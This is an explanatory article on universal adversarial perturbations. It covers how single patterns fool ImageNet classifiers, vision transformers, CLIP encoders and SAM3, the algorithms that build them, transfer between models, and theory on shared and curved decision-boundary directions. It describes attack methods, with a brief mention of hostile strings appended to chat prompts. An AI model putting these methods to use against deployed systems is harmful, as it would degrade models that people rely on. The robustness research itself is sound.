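# What universal adversarial perturbations reveal about shared features inside models

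## What a universal perturbation is and what a shared direction would mean

A universal adversarial perturbation is one fixed change that makes a machine-learning model err on most of the inputs it is added to. For an image classifier, the change is usually a faint pattern laid over the picture. For a chat model, it can be a string of text appended to a request. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016). For each of six image-recognition networks, they found a barely visible pattern that changed the predicted label of most photographs.

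Earlier attacks tailored the change to each input, so it is odd that a single change can fool a model on thousands of unrelated photographs. A common explanation is that the model's decisions depend on a small number of directions that all these inputs share, and that the perturbation pushes inputs along one of them. If so, universal perturbations are evidence about how models work internally. But "direction" has several meanings in this literature, and researchers often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

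### Classifiers, boundaries and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label. A computer stores a colour picture as a list of numbers, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each is a list of 150,528 numbers, or a point in a 150,528-dimensional space called input space. A neural network transforms this list in stages called layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called its activation for that input, from the previous list. The last layer gives one score per label, and the network returns the label with the highest score. The region labelled "cat" and the region labelled "dog" meet at the decision boundary, where the two scores tie. The shortest path from an input to the boundary meets it at a right angle, along the boundary's normal vector.

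Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that this shortest way is very short. They searched for the smallest change to an input that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled the resulting pictures "ostrich", though they looked unchanged to a person. They called the altered inputs adversarial examples. Random noise does far less damage. When noise made handwritten digits barely readable to a person, half were still classified correctly, while adversarial changes about one sixteenth as strong left none classified correctly.

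The size of a perturbation is usually measured in one of two ways. The L2 norm is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allowed an L2 norm of 2,000 or an L∞ norm of 10. The images had average norms of about 50,000 and 250, so each limit was about 4 percent of the average. The two limits are not interchangeable, because a pattern that changes each of an image's 150,528 numbers by 10 meets the L∞ limit but has an L2 norm of nearly 3,900.

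### One vector for many inputs

Write $\hat{k}(x)$ for the label that a classifier gives to input $x$. A vector $v$ is a universal perturbation, in the definition of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, if it meets two conditions:

$$\|v\| \le \xi \quad\text{and}\quad P\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

The number $\xi$ caps the size of the vector, and $1-\delta$ is the share of inputs from the classifier's usual data distribution whose label must change. This share is called the fooling rate, and it includes inputs whose label changes from wrong to right. A targeted perturbation must also produce one chosen output. "Universal" here refers only to inputs. When a perturbation made using only one model also works on another, this is called transfer.

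A linear classifier shows how one vector can work as a perturbation for many points. Suppose each input has two coordinates and its label is the sign of the score $w\cdot x = 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$, with $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. The decision boundary is the line where the score is zero, and $w$ is a unit vector normal to it everywhere. Adding the vector $v = -1.3w = (-0.78, -1.04)$ to any point lowers its score by exactly 1.3.

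| Point | Score | After adding $v$ | After adding $-v$ | After adding $(1.04, -0.78)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1.2 | −0.1 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | −0.5 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | −0.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| (−1, −0.5) | −1.0 | −2.3 | 0.3 | −1.0 |

The vector $v$ flips all three positive points. The vector in the last column has the same length but flips nothing, because it runs parallel to the boundary. The fourth point starts on the negative side, where $v$ pushes it further from the boundary and $-v$ flips it. This classifier therefore has a universal direction, meaning that either $v$ or $-v$ flips each point, but no single vector flips points on both sides. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) draw this distinction in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* and note that one vector can fool a two-label linear classifier on only half the data when the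 labels are equally common. That limit comes from having two labels. With 1,000 equally common labels, a vector that moved every input into one label's region would change 99.9 percent of the predictions.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such a small push is enough in a real picture. If no number may change by more than $\epsilon$, the most effective change moves every number by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With $n$ numbers and weights of average size $m$, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though the L∞ norm stays fixed. For 150,000 numbers, an average weight size of 0.01 and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the score moves by 10.5. The paper tests this on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack used a single pattern, a universal direction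 like the one in the table, added for one digit and subtracted for the other. It raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly around each input. They also argued that "it is the direction that matters most", which would explain why perturbations carry over between inputs. The near-linearity is doubtful, since *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports strongly non-linear behaviour even within a small distance of an input, and more of it along the adversarial direction than along random ones. One direction could still work for many inputs, because a function can change slope many times along a path and still rise steadily. But the finding makes the two-coordinate classifier only an analogy for a deep network.

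### Counting directions

A deep network's boundary bends, so its normal vector differs from input to input. Singular values show roughly how many directions are needed to describe these vectors. For a collection of vectors, each scaled to length 1, the first singular value measures how much of the collection lies along the single line that fits it best. The second measures how much of the remainder lies along the best line perpendicular to the first, and so on. The four normals in the table all lie along $w$, so the first singular value is 2 and the rest are 0. Two perpendicular vectors give two singular values of 1. Vectors scattered at random over many dimensions give a long list of singular values that declines slowly, while a steep drop means that most of the vectors lie near a subspace, the set of all combinations of a few directions.

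A linear classifier with $L$ labels has one weight vector per label, and the normals to its decision boundaries are differences between pairs of these vectors. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that these differences span only $L-1$ dimensions, so with 1,000 labels they span 999 dimensions of a 150,528-dimensional input space. In deep networks, the normals need not lie in such a small subspace. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) gathers the separate perturbations for a set of handwritten digits and finds that they lie mostly in a small subspace when the network had ordinary training, but not when its training included adversarial examples. Even if the normals are concentrated in a few directions, a universal perturbation may not exist. If half the normals point along $w$ and half along $-w$, they all lie along one line, but any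 single vector still fails on half the inputs.

### Feature directions inside a network

So far the directions have been directions in input space. Researchers who study the internals of networks usually mean something else. They look at a layer's activation, which is also a list of numbers and so also a point in a space, and ask how it encodes features: properties of the input that the model detects and uses, such as an edge, a texture or a harmful intent. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a feature corresponds to a direction in this activation space. In the formulation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the activation $h(x)$ is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

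$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i ,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the input $x$. Projecting $h(x)$ onto $\phi_i$ then roughly measures the feature, and adding a multiple of $\phi_i$ to the activation changes the model's behaviour accordingly. A layer may hold more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition, and then the directions overlap.

The idea owes much of its appeal to word vectors, in which "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that this success depended on the test. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75 percent of such analogies on one benchmark but under 30 percent on a larger one. The survey also distinguishes a strong hypothesis, that all features are linear, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version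 has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models place around a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can say that any feature that fails a test is not one of the linear ones. The survey therefore recommends that every claim specify the model, the layer, the feature and the data. Its example is a network trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear readout of the network's activations distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but distinguished "my piece" from "your piece" with 99 percent accuracy.

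They also distinguish between a direction that lets a linear readout find a feature in the activations and a direction that the model uses to produce its output. This distinction matters a great deal for perturbations, and only an intervention on the activations can establish that the model uses a direction. Szegedy and colleagues gave an early reason for caution in the paper that introduced adversarial examples. They picked random directions in activation space, looked at the images that lay furthest along each, and found that these images had as much in common as the images that most activated a single unit. The apparent meaning of a direction is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it.

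### Three claims about shared directions

A universal perturbation seems at first sight to support three claims at once.

The claim about input directions is that the changes that carry inputs over their nearest boundaries lie mostly in a small subspace of input space. If this is true, the singular values of the matrix of normals to those boundaries drop steeply, and a random vector from that subspace changes more labels than a random vector of the same length from the whole space. A perturbation computed from a few hundred images should also work on new ones.

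The mechanistic claim is that a few activation directions in some layer control the behaviour in question. If so, the perturbation should shift the activations of any input along those directions. Adding that shift to a clean input's activations should reproduce the behaviour, and removing it from a perturbed input's activations should undo the attack.

A universal perturbation and a shared internal direction don't imply each other. Suppose a classifier computes a point's distance from the origin and labels the point "outside" if the distance exceeds 1. A single internal number determines its output, but its boundary is a circle, whose normals point in every direction. For a ring of points at distance 1.1, no single vector of any length moves even half of them inside. Conversely, a pattern that fools a network on most images can still shift their activations in different directions, because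 a non-linear layer's response to the pattern depends on the image it is added to.

The claim about models is that separately trained networks share directions. If they do, perturbations made for one should transfer to others. Szegedy and colleagues found early support for this. Perturbations made for one digit classifier caused a 20 percent error rate in a second, similar one, while stronger random noise caused no errors. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that perturbations become more alike when averaged over independent networks, and that recognisable shapes, such as a frog, emerge. We would expect this if each perturbation combined a shared part with noise specific to one network.

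Transfer does not establish which space the networks share directions in. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* with two networks that compute the same function using different internal representations. The classifier in the table can illustrate it. Suppose a second network first turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into the activation $(x_2, -x_1)$ and then scores that with the weights $(0.8, -0.6)$. It gives every input the same score as the original, so adding $v$ to the input flips the same three points. Adding $v$ to its activation changes no score, because $v$ is perpendicular to the new weights. Gupta and colleagues show that when a random rotation relates the two internal spaces, the best activation-space attack on one network is as likely to help the other as to harm it, and the effect shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. In a layer of 4,096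 dimensions, their formula gives an average effect about 1.2 percent as large as on the original network. Transfer of an input pattern is therefore good evidence that two models respond to similar things, but almost no evidence that they represent those things along the same internal directions. Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction for networks in general, finding decent support for recurring algorithms across models and weaker, more fragile support for a common internal representation.

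### Rival explanations

Universal perturbations might also have causes other than a compact internal code, such as patterns in the training data. If a pattern predicts a label in the data, a network can learn to use it even if a person would consider it irrelevant, and an attacker can then add the pattern to any input. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) describes this idea as networks learning features that are highly predictive but brittle. If this explanation is right, the pattern should predict the label in the training set, networks with very different designs should share the weakness if they learned from the same data, and removing the pattern from the data should remove the weakness.

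Architecture might also explain universal perturbations. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) built artificial datasets in which two classes differ along exactly one direction of input space, with noise in all the others. Several standard image networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, but for many choices of the direction they did worse on new data than a simple linear model, and did badly. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers removed the pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values into one. They could also compute an architecture's preferred directions before training. If architecture explains universal perturbations, the sensitive directions should exist in an untrained network and remain when the dataset changes.

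The remaining candidate is a bottleneck in the flow of information. Pooling is one example, since it discards more of the signal in some directions than in others. Language models have another, because they process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and only the attention layers move information between token positions. The other layers work on each position separately. A hostile string could therefore succeed by drawing attention away from the rest of the prompt, without changing any feature direction for what the prompt means. Blocking attention to the string is a poor test of this explanation, because everything the string does passes through attention, so the block would disable it under any explanation. A better test is to check whether a string's success tracks the share of attention it receives or the distance it moves the activations along a feature direction.

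## One pattern that fools ImageNet classifiers on most images

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs sorted under 1,000 labels, and in the 2010s it was the standard test of image recognition. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues searched for universal perturbations of six ImageNet classifiers. All six were convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters over every part of a picture. They used 10,000 training photographs, ten per label, for the search and tested the perturbations on 50,000 others.

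### Building the pattern from small pushes

The algorithm starts from a blank pattern, $v = 0$, and takes the photographs one at a time. It adds the current pattern to a photograph and checks the label. If the label has changed, it goes on to the next photograph. Otherwise it looks for the shortest extra push that takes the perturbed photograph over the decision boundary,

$$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad\text{such that}\quad \hat{k}(x_i+v+r) \ne \hat{k}(x_i),$$

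and adds this push to the pattern. (An exact search is impractical in a deep network, so the researchers used an approximate one.) The sum may now be too large, in which case the algorithm replaces it with the nearest vector of allowed size. Under the L2 limit, this means shrinking the whole vector to a length of 2,000. Under the L∞ limit, it means cutting every number above 10 back to 10 and every number below −10 back to −10. The algorithm keeps passing through the photographs until the fooling rate on them reaches a chosen target.

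This loop isn't guaranteed to succeed. The push that takes the second photograph over its boundary can bring the first one back, and the size limit keeps discarding part of the accumulated pattern. The loop works only if pushes computed for different photographs tend to reinforce one another. Rechecking each photograph also matters. When the researchers instead added up separate adversarial perturbations for all the photographs and scaled the sum to the same length, the result fooled CaffeNet, one of the six networks, far less often.

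### How well the patterns worked

The patterns changed the labels of 78 to 94 percent of the new photographs, depending on the network, without changing any colour value by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Under the L2 limit, the range was 82 to 90 percent. These rates were within 2.5 percentage points of those on the photographs that the algorithm had used, so the patterns were not merely overfitted to those photographs. For GoogLeNet, 500 photographs, one for every two labels, were enough to produce a pattern that fooled the network on more than 30 percent of new ones.

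Some of these figures have proved hard to match. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025), Zhang, Xu and colleagues reran the algorithm on GoogLeNet and got fooling rates of 55 percent using 10,000 photographs and 16 percent using 500. Their newer method reaches 93 and 88 percent respectively under the same limit, and averages 96 percent over five classic networks. The 2017 rates are therefore a poor guide to how resistant each network was. VGG-16 seemed fairly resistant at 78 percent, but the newer method fools it on 98 percent of photographs.

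Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested each pattern on the other five networks. The table gives the fooling rates under the L∞ limit of 10, rounded to whole percentages, with the most similar networks next to each other.

| Pattern made on | CaffeNet | VGG-F | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93 | 74 | 40 | 40 | 48 | 48 |
| VGG-F | 72 | 94 | 42 | 42 | 48 | 47 |
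| VGG-16 | 56 | 63 | 78 | 73 | 57 | 63 |
| VGG-19 | 57 | 64 | 74 | 78 | 54 | 58 |
| GoogLeNet | 44 | 46 | 39 | 40 | 79 | 46 |
| ResNet-152 | 46 | 46 | 47 | 46 | 51 | 84 |

Every pattern fooled every other network on at least 39 percent of photographs, while random noise of similar size changes roughly one label in ten. Transfer was strongest between VGG-F and CaffeNet, which are both shallow, and between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have similar designs. The VGG-19 pattern fooled VGG-F on 64 percent of photographs, but the VGG-F pattern fooled VGG-19 on only 42 percent. The networks clearly share a weakness, but because all six are convolutional and learned from the same photographs, the table cannot show whether it comes from the data or the design.

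The errors were concentrated in a few labels. For GoogLeNet, the researchers drew an arrow from one label to another whenever the pattern sent most photographs of the first to the second. The arrows formed separate clusters, and nearly all the arrows in each cluster led to the same label. The researchers had not programmed the algorithm to target these "dominant labels". They suspected that these labels occupy large regions of input space, which would make them easy to reach from many starting points. The pattern might instead contain something the network treats as evidence for those labels, an idea later researchers tested.

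Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then tried to remove the weakness by retraining. They computed ten universal patterns for VGG-F and trained it for five more passes through the data, adding one of the ten to about half of the photographs, just strongly enough to fool the network. A new pattern computed for the retrained network fooled it on 76.2 percent of images, down from 93.7. After a second round with ten new patterns, the rate was 80.0 percent, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2. If the weakness had lain along one direction, training against that direction should have removed most of it. The high remaining rate suggests that the network was vulnerable along many directions, though brief retraining on ten patterns is a weak defence.

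### How many directions

The abstract of the 2017 paper warns of "single directions in the input space" that an attacker could exploit. Every pattern is trivially a single direction, but the paper's measurements also provide evidence on whether a network has only one such direction or a handful.

A random vector spreads its length over all $d$ dimensions of input space, so only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length points along the normal to any given decision boundary. To cross a boundary at distance $r$, it needs a length of about $\sqrt{d}\,r$, which the researchers estimate at 20,000 for most ImageNet photographs. Since $\sqrt{d}$ is about 390, the boundary must be only about 50 away. A universal pattern of length 2,000 is therefore about forty times as long as a perturbation tailored to one photograph, and a tenth as long as a random vector would need to be. On CaffeNet, a universal pattern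 of this length had a fooling rate of 85 percent, compared with 10 percent for a random vector of the same length.

If the normals at different photographs pointed in unrelated directions, a universal pattern should do little better than a random one. To measure how related they are, the researchers computed the singular values of CaffeNet's normals at many photographs. These fell much faster than the singular values of random vectors, so most of the normals lie near a subspace much smaller than the input space. The researchers then made a random combination, with length 2,000, of the 100 directions with the largest singular values. When they added it to photographs not used in the calculation, it fooled the network on nearly 38 percent of them.

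A rough calculation shows why this subspace helps so much. A random vector of length 2,000 in 100 dimensions moves a photograph by about $2000/\sqrt{100} = 200$ along any normal within the subspace, while one from the full space moves it by about 5. If every boundary were flat and 50 away, with its normal inside the subspace, the vector from the subspace would push about 40 percent of photographs across their boundaries. It would fail on the rest because it pushes the wrong way half the time and sometimes falls short. This is close to the measured 38 percent partly by luck. Real boundaries curve and real distances vary, and the same calculation predicts almost no success for a random vector from the full space, which fooled CaffeNet 10 percent of the time.

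The researchers chose the figure of 100, so it does not measure the subspace's dimension. Another of their experiments gives a rough lower estimate. They ran the algorithm on GoogLeNet five times, with the photographs in a different order each time. The five patterns look alike, but after scaling to length 1, no two had an inner product above 0.1. (Identical unit vectors have an inner product of 1, and perpendicular ones 0.) The squares of a unit vector's coordinates add up to 1, so in $m$ dimensions each is $1/m$ on average, and the inner product of two random unit vectors is typically about $1/\sqrt{m}$ in size. That is 0.45 in five dimensions and 0.1 in 100, so the lower estimate is about 100.

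If the five patterns were random draws from a 100-dimensional subspace, about one pair in three would have an overlap larger than 0.1, positive or negative, and all ten pairs would stay within that limit only about 2 percent of the time. With 400 dimensions, all ten would stay within it about 63 percent of the time. The patterns therefore resemble random draws from a subspace of at least a hundred dimensions, and several hundred would fit better. That is still a small fraction of the image space's 150,528 dimensions.

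The weak point of this argument is that the patterns are not random draws. Each could consist of a part common to all five runs and a remainder specific to its own run, with the remainders perpendicular to one another. Two patterns could then have an inner product of only 0.1 even though the common part had 32 percent of each pattern's length. In a pattern of length 2,000, the common part would be about 630 long, or twelve times the typical distance to the boundary. One shared direction could therefore cause most of the misclassifications even though the patterns look almost perpendicular. Ruling this out would require patterns that each fool the classifier on their own and have no part in common.

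### Disturbing a hidden layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, made universal patterns without using labels or decision boundaries at all. They looked for the input change that most disturbs one hidden layer. For a small change $\varepsilon$, the layer's activation changes by approximately $J(x)\varepsilon$, where the Jacobian $J(x)$ is a table of slopes that gives the effect of each input number on each number in the activation. The slopes depend on the photograph. They therefore chose one $\varepsilon$ for a whole batch of photographs $x_1, \dots, x_b$, by solving

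$$\max_{\varepsilon} \sum_{j=1}^{b} \|J(x_j)\,\varepsilon\|_q^q \quad\text{with}\quad \|\varepsilon\|_\infty = 10 .$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_q$ is a measure of size that gives more weight to the largest numbers as $q$ grows, and most of the experiments used $q = 10$. Solving the problem means stacking the Jacobians into one tall matrix and finding the input direction that this matrix stretches most, a generalised form of its first singular vector. The power method finds this direction without storing the matrix, which would take up about 30 terabytes for 64 photographs and an early layer of VGG-19. The method starts with any vector, multiplies it by the matrix and then by the matrix's transpose, rescales it, and repeats. The part of the vector that the matrix stretches most grows fastest and soon dominates.

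With 64 photographs, the best patterns had fooling rates of 60 percent on VGG-19, 52 percent on VGG-16 and 44 percent on ResNet-50. With 16 photographs, the rate on VGG-19 was still 56 percent. When Khrulkov and Oseledets ran the 2017 algorithm for comparison, it reached about 20 percent with 128 photographs. Layers near the input generally gave stronger patterns than layers near the output. Within a network, however, the layer the pattern disturbed most did not always give the highest fooling rate.

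Many of the patterns look like dense tangles of edges and closely resemble published pictures of what most strongly activates the units in an edge-detecting layer of GoogLeNet. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that all these networks learn to detect edges, whatever their design, and that false edges cause errors in all of them. Their transfer results fit this idea. The VGG-19 pattern, which had an especially clear edge-like structure, fooled VGG-16 on 60 percent of photographs and ResNet-50 on 47 percent, more than either network's own pattern did. But the resemblance is indirect evidence, and the researchers did not show that the edge detectors cause the errors.

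The method also gives little support to the claim that a few activation directions control the behaviour, because it maximises only the total size of the disturbance, regardless of the direction each photograph's activation moves in.

### Why waves fool convolutional networks

The design of convolutional networks offers another explanation for such patterns. In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) studied how these networks respond to Fourier waves, which are pictures of evenly spaced stripes whose brightness rises and falls smoothly. Two whole numbers specify each wave, one for how many times it repeats across the picture and one for how many times it repeats down. Any picture is a sum of these waves.

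A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so without a non-linear step it can only strengthen, weaken or shift a wave. A stack of such layers multiplies each wave's strength by a factor that depends on the wave. The input direction that the stack amplifies most is therefore a single wave, with some mixture of colours. Tsuzuku and Sato proved this for linear layers that treat the picture's opposite edges as joined. If a layer also shrinks the picture, for instance by averaging neighbouring values, the most sensitive direction combines a few waves.

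Real networks have non-linear steps, so the proof is only a guide to which patterns to try. The researchers tried one wave after another and recorded how often the predicted label changed. They then chose a single wave to use on four ImageNet networks. Under the L∞ limit of 10, it had fooling rates of 35 to 50 percent, against 8 to 12 percent for random noise. The best of the published 2017 patterns, which have 150,528 adjustable numbers compared with the wave's two, fooled the same networks on 46 to 65 percent of photographs.

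On datasets of smaller images, Tsuzuku and Sato found hundreds of waves that each fooled a network regardless of the input. Waves that repeat a different number of times across the image are exactly perpendicular, so they share no component that could explain why they all work. For these networks, at least, this rules out a single hidden direction as the cause. Waves may also explain why GoogLeNet's five patterns look alike but barely overlap, since a wave shifted sideways by a quarter of its wavelength looks the same but is perpendicular to the original. The 2017 patterns do contain a lot of the low and middle frequencies to which ImageNet networks are most sensitive.

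Fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from the whole image, mostly lacked this weakness, as expected if convolution causes it. But the training data also matter. Three convolutional designs changed 51 to 96 percent of their predictions on CIFAR, two collections of small colour photographs. On handwritten digits, the same designs changed fewer than 1 percent, even when the wave was three times as strong. Convolution seems to make waves the likely weak point, but whether a trained network has this weakness depends on what it learned.

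A network's training objective also affects its vulnerability to universal perturbations. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared ResNet-50 networks trained on the same photographs with different objectives. Universal perturbations cut the accuracy of the network trained on labels by 50 percent. They cut accuracy by 38 percent for MoCoV3, which learned without labels to recognise two altered versions of a photograph as the same, and by 77 percent for MoCoV1, an early version of the same method.

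### Current image models

The singular values and overlaps above come from CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, designs from the first half of the 2010s. Many image models are now vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and use attention to pass information between them. Most work on universal patterns for these models measures how often the patterns succeed, and it is much less clear how many directions are involved.

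Transformers are also vulnerable to universal perturbations. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) made patterns for two transformers, using the L∞ limit of 10, that raised their error rates to 85 and 94 percent. Patterns made on convolutional networks had almost no effect on the transformers, which got 12 to 14 percent of images wrong, compared with 9 and 11 percent without any pattern. Universal perturbations therefore don't require convolution, but convolution may well account for much of the transfer between convolutional networks.

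Transfer in the opposite direction is stronger. A pattern that Zhang and colleagues made on a vision transformer changed the labels of 55 percent of photographs on average across five convolutional networks. This is consistent with transformers being sensitive to some of the same features as convolutional networks, but not to the stripes and fine textures that convolution favours. MLP-Mixer, which also works on patches but uses fully connected layers in place of attention, does not fit this account. Every pattern that Benz and colleagues tried on it, whatever its source, produced an error rate above 95 percent, and they had no explanation for this.

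Newer models learn from far larger collections than ImageNet, often by matching pictures to captions. CLIP is the best-known family of these models, and many chat models use its image encoders to process pictures. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) tested one pattern, with an L∞ limit of 12, on nine encoders that were not used to make it. On average, the encoders lost 63 percent of their accuracy on ImageNet and 76 percent across eight datasets. The same pattern lowered the caption scores of BLIP2, a system that describes pictures in words, by 64 percent on a standard dataset. Training on widely varied pictures has evidently not removed the shared weakness.

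Segmentation models have the same weakness. SAM3 takes a picture and the name of a concept, such as "dog", and outlines every instance it finds. In *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026) made one pattern from 100 pictures, with an L∞ limit of 8, and used it for every concept. The pattern reduced the precision of the outlines, averaged over five datasets, from 59.4 to 18.7. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) had already reported a pattern that works across prompts on SAM2, SAM3's predecessor.

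Some methods hardly worked on SAM3. One general-purpose method, adapted to the model and given the same size limit and training images, lowered the precision only to 57.8. When Wang and colleagues removed the parts of their own method one at a time, it weakened most without the part that pushes the image encoder's activations away from their normal values. Khrulkov and Oseledets had relied on the same principle nine years earlier, that disturbing an internal representation enough spoils whatever the model computes from it.

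## Shared curved directions and the classifications they carry

CaffeNet's normals lie mostly near a small subspace, but this alone does not explain how one pattern can fool the network on 85 percent of photographs. In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved two theorems about when a small universal perturbation must exist. One treats the decision boundary near each input as flat, and the other lets it curve. For simplicity, both assume that every input is the same distance from its nearest boundary, and they use that distance as the unit of length.

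### Flat boundaries

Suppose that the normals at nearly all inputs lie in a subspace of $m$ dimensions, and that the boundary near each input is like a flat wall. The flat theorem then guarantees a universal direction of limited length. That is, there is a vector $v$ with

$$\|v\| \le \frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta}, \qquad e \approx 2.718,$$

such that either $v$ or $-v$ changes the label of at least a share $1-\delta$ of the inputs. If the normals lie only near the subspace, the limit is somewhat larger.

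The proof fixes one input and draws $v$ at random from the vectors of length $\rho$ in the subspace. Either $v$ or $-v$ crosses the wall if the component of $v$ along the normal is at least 1 in size. For a random vector in $m$ dimensions, this component is typically about $\rho/\sqrt{m}$, and when $\rho = \sqrt{em}/\delta$, the chance that it is smaller than 1 is at most $\delta$. This holds for every input, so the success rate averaged over all inputs and random vectors is at least $1-\delta$. Some vector must do at least as well as the average, and that vector is the universal direction.

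For ImageNet, the limit is about 110 times the length of a minimal perturbation if $m = 100$, the number of directions in the CaffeNet experiment, and $\delta = 0.15$, which matches the fooling rate of 85 percent. The pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found was only about 39 times as long as a minimal perturbation. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved that, when boundaries are not too curved, random noise in a $d$-dimensional input space must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as a minimal perturbation to fool the classifier. For these images, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388.

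The gap between 110 and 39 doesn't refute the flat model, because the theorem only sets an upper limit. Some vector no longer than 110 must work, but a much shorter one may work too. The limit is also loose. If we use the actual distribution of a random component instead of the theorem's inequality, a length of 53 is enough. At a length of 39, a random vector from the subspace would still work for about 80 percent of photographs, and an attacker who chose the best vector could do better. For the whole space of 150,528 dimensions, the theorem's formula gives about 4,300, eleven times the estimate of 388 for random noise.

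A more serious weakness of the flat model is that it allows the perturbation to take either sign. Each sign alone would fool only about 40 percent, while the CaffeNet pattern fooled 85 percent with one sign. Setting $m = 100$ may also favor the model, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the normals of deep networks typically need more dimensions than there are labels. With 999 dimensions, the limit is about 347, close to what random noise needs.

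Extra dimensions make an attack harder in the flat theorem, but easier if the attacker can choose a new vector for each photograph. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard showed that the best vector within a random $m$-dimensional subspace needs to be only about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the minimal perturbation, where $d$ is the dimension of the input space. If $m$ is 1 percent of $d$, the vector is about ten times as long.

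### Boundaries that curve around the input

A boundary has positive curvature when it bends around the input, as the wall of a round room bends around a person inside. If the room has a radius of 5 and the person stands 1 away from the nearest point of the wall, they are 4 from the centre. A person who walks at a right angle to the direction of that nearest point would never reach a flat wall, but they reach the round wall after a distance of $\sqrt{5^2-4^2} = 3$, whether they turn left or right.

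The curved theorem uses this effect. It requires a subspace of $m$ dimensions in which, for almost every input and most directions $v$, the boundary curves around the input at least as tightly as a circle of a certain size. The number $\kappa$ measures how tight this circle is. (In the quadratic approximation that the theorem uses, a circle of radius $R$ has $\kappa = 1/(2R)$, so the round room has $\kappa = 0.1$.) The theorem makes no assumption about the normals. It guarantees a universal perturbation, a single vector with one sign, whose length is at most

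$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}} .$$

Its fooling rate is at least $1-\delta-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the largest share of directions in the subspace that fail the curvature condition at any typical input.

The proof again draws a random vector and averages over inputs. In many dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given normal, so it moves the input almost parallel to the wall. The wall curves into the input's path after a distance of about $1/\sqrt{\kappa}$, which is the second term. For the round room this term is 3.2, close to the exact value of 3. The first term adds a margin for inputs that the random vector happens to push slightly away from the nearest wall. These pushes shrink as $m$ grows, so extra dimensions help the attacker here.

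Even gentle curvature can give a limit close to the length of the ImageNet pattern. With $m = 100$, $\delta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0$, circles with a radius of 60 minimal perturbations give a limit of about 38, which is roughly that length. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not calculate the limit for CaffeNet, so this does not show that its boundaries curve that much. Both theorems also require their simple picture of the boundary to hold as far out as the perturbation reaches, which is a strong assumption at dozens of times the distance to the nearest boundary.

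### Drawing perturbations at random

A direct comparison of the two subspaces gives better evidence. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs with ten labels. For each of 100 training images, they found the nearest boundary point and computed the Hessian at that point. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives that shows how quickly the boundary's slope changes in each direction. They kept the part of it parallel to the boundary, averaged over the 100 images, and took the subspace spanned by the directions with the largest positive curvature. On images they had not used, the boundary was still positively curved along most directions in this subspace, as long as the subspace had few dimensions.

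They then drew random vectors from the curved subspace and scaled them to one fifth of the length that random noise needs to fool the network on most images. By the $\sqrt{d}$ rule, this is about 11 times the length of a minimal perturbation. These vectors fooled the network on nearly 85 percent of unseen images. The 2017 algorithm needed at least 2,000 training images to reach a similar rate. Random vectors of the same length from the subspace of normals fooled the network on far fewer images.

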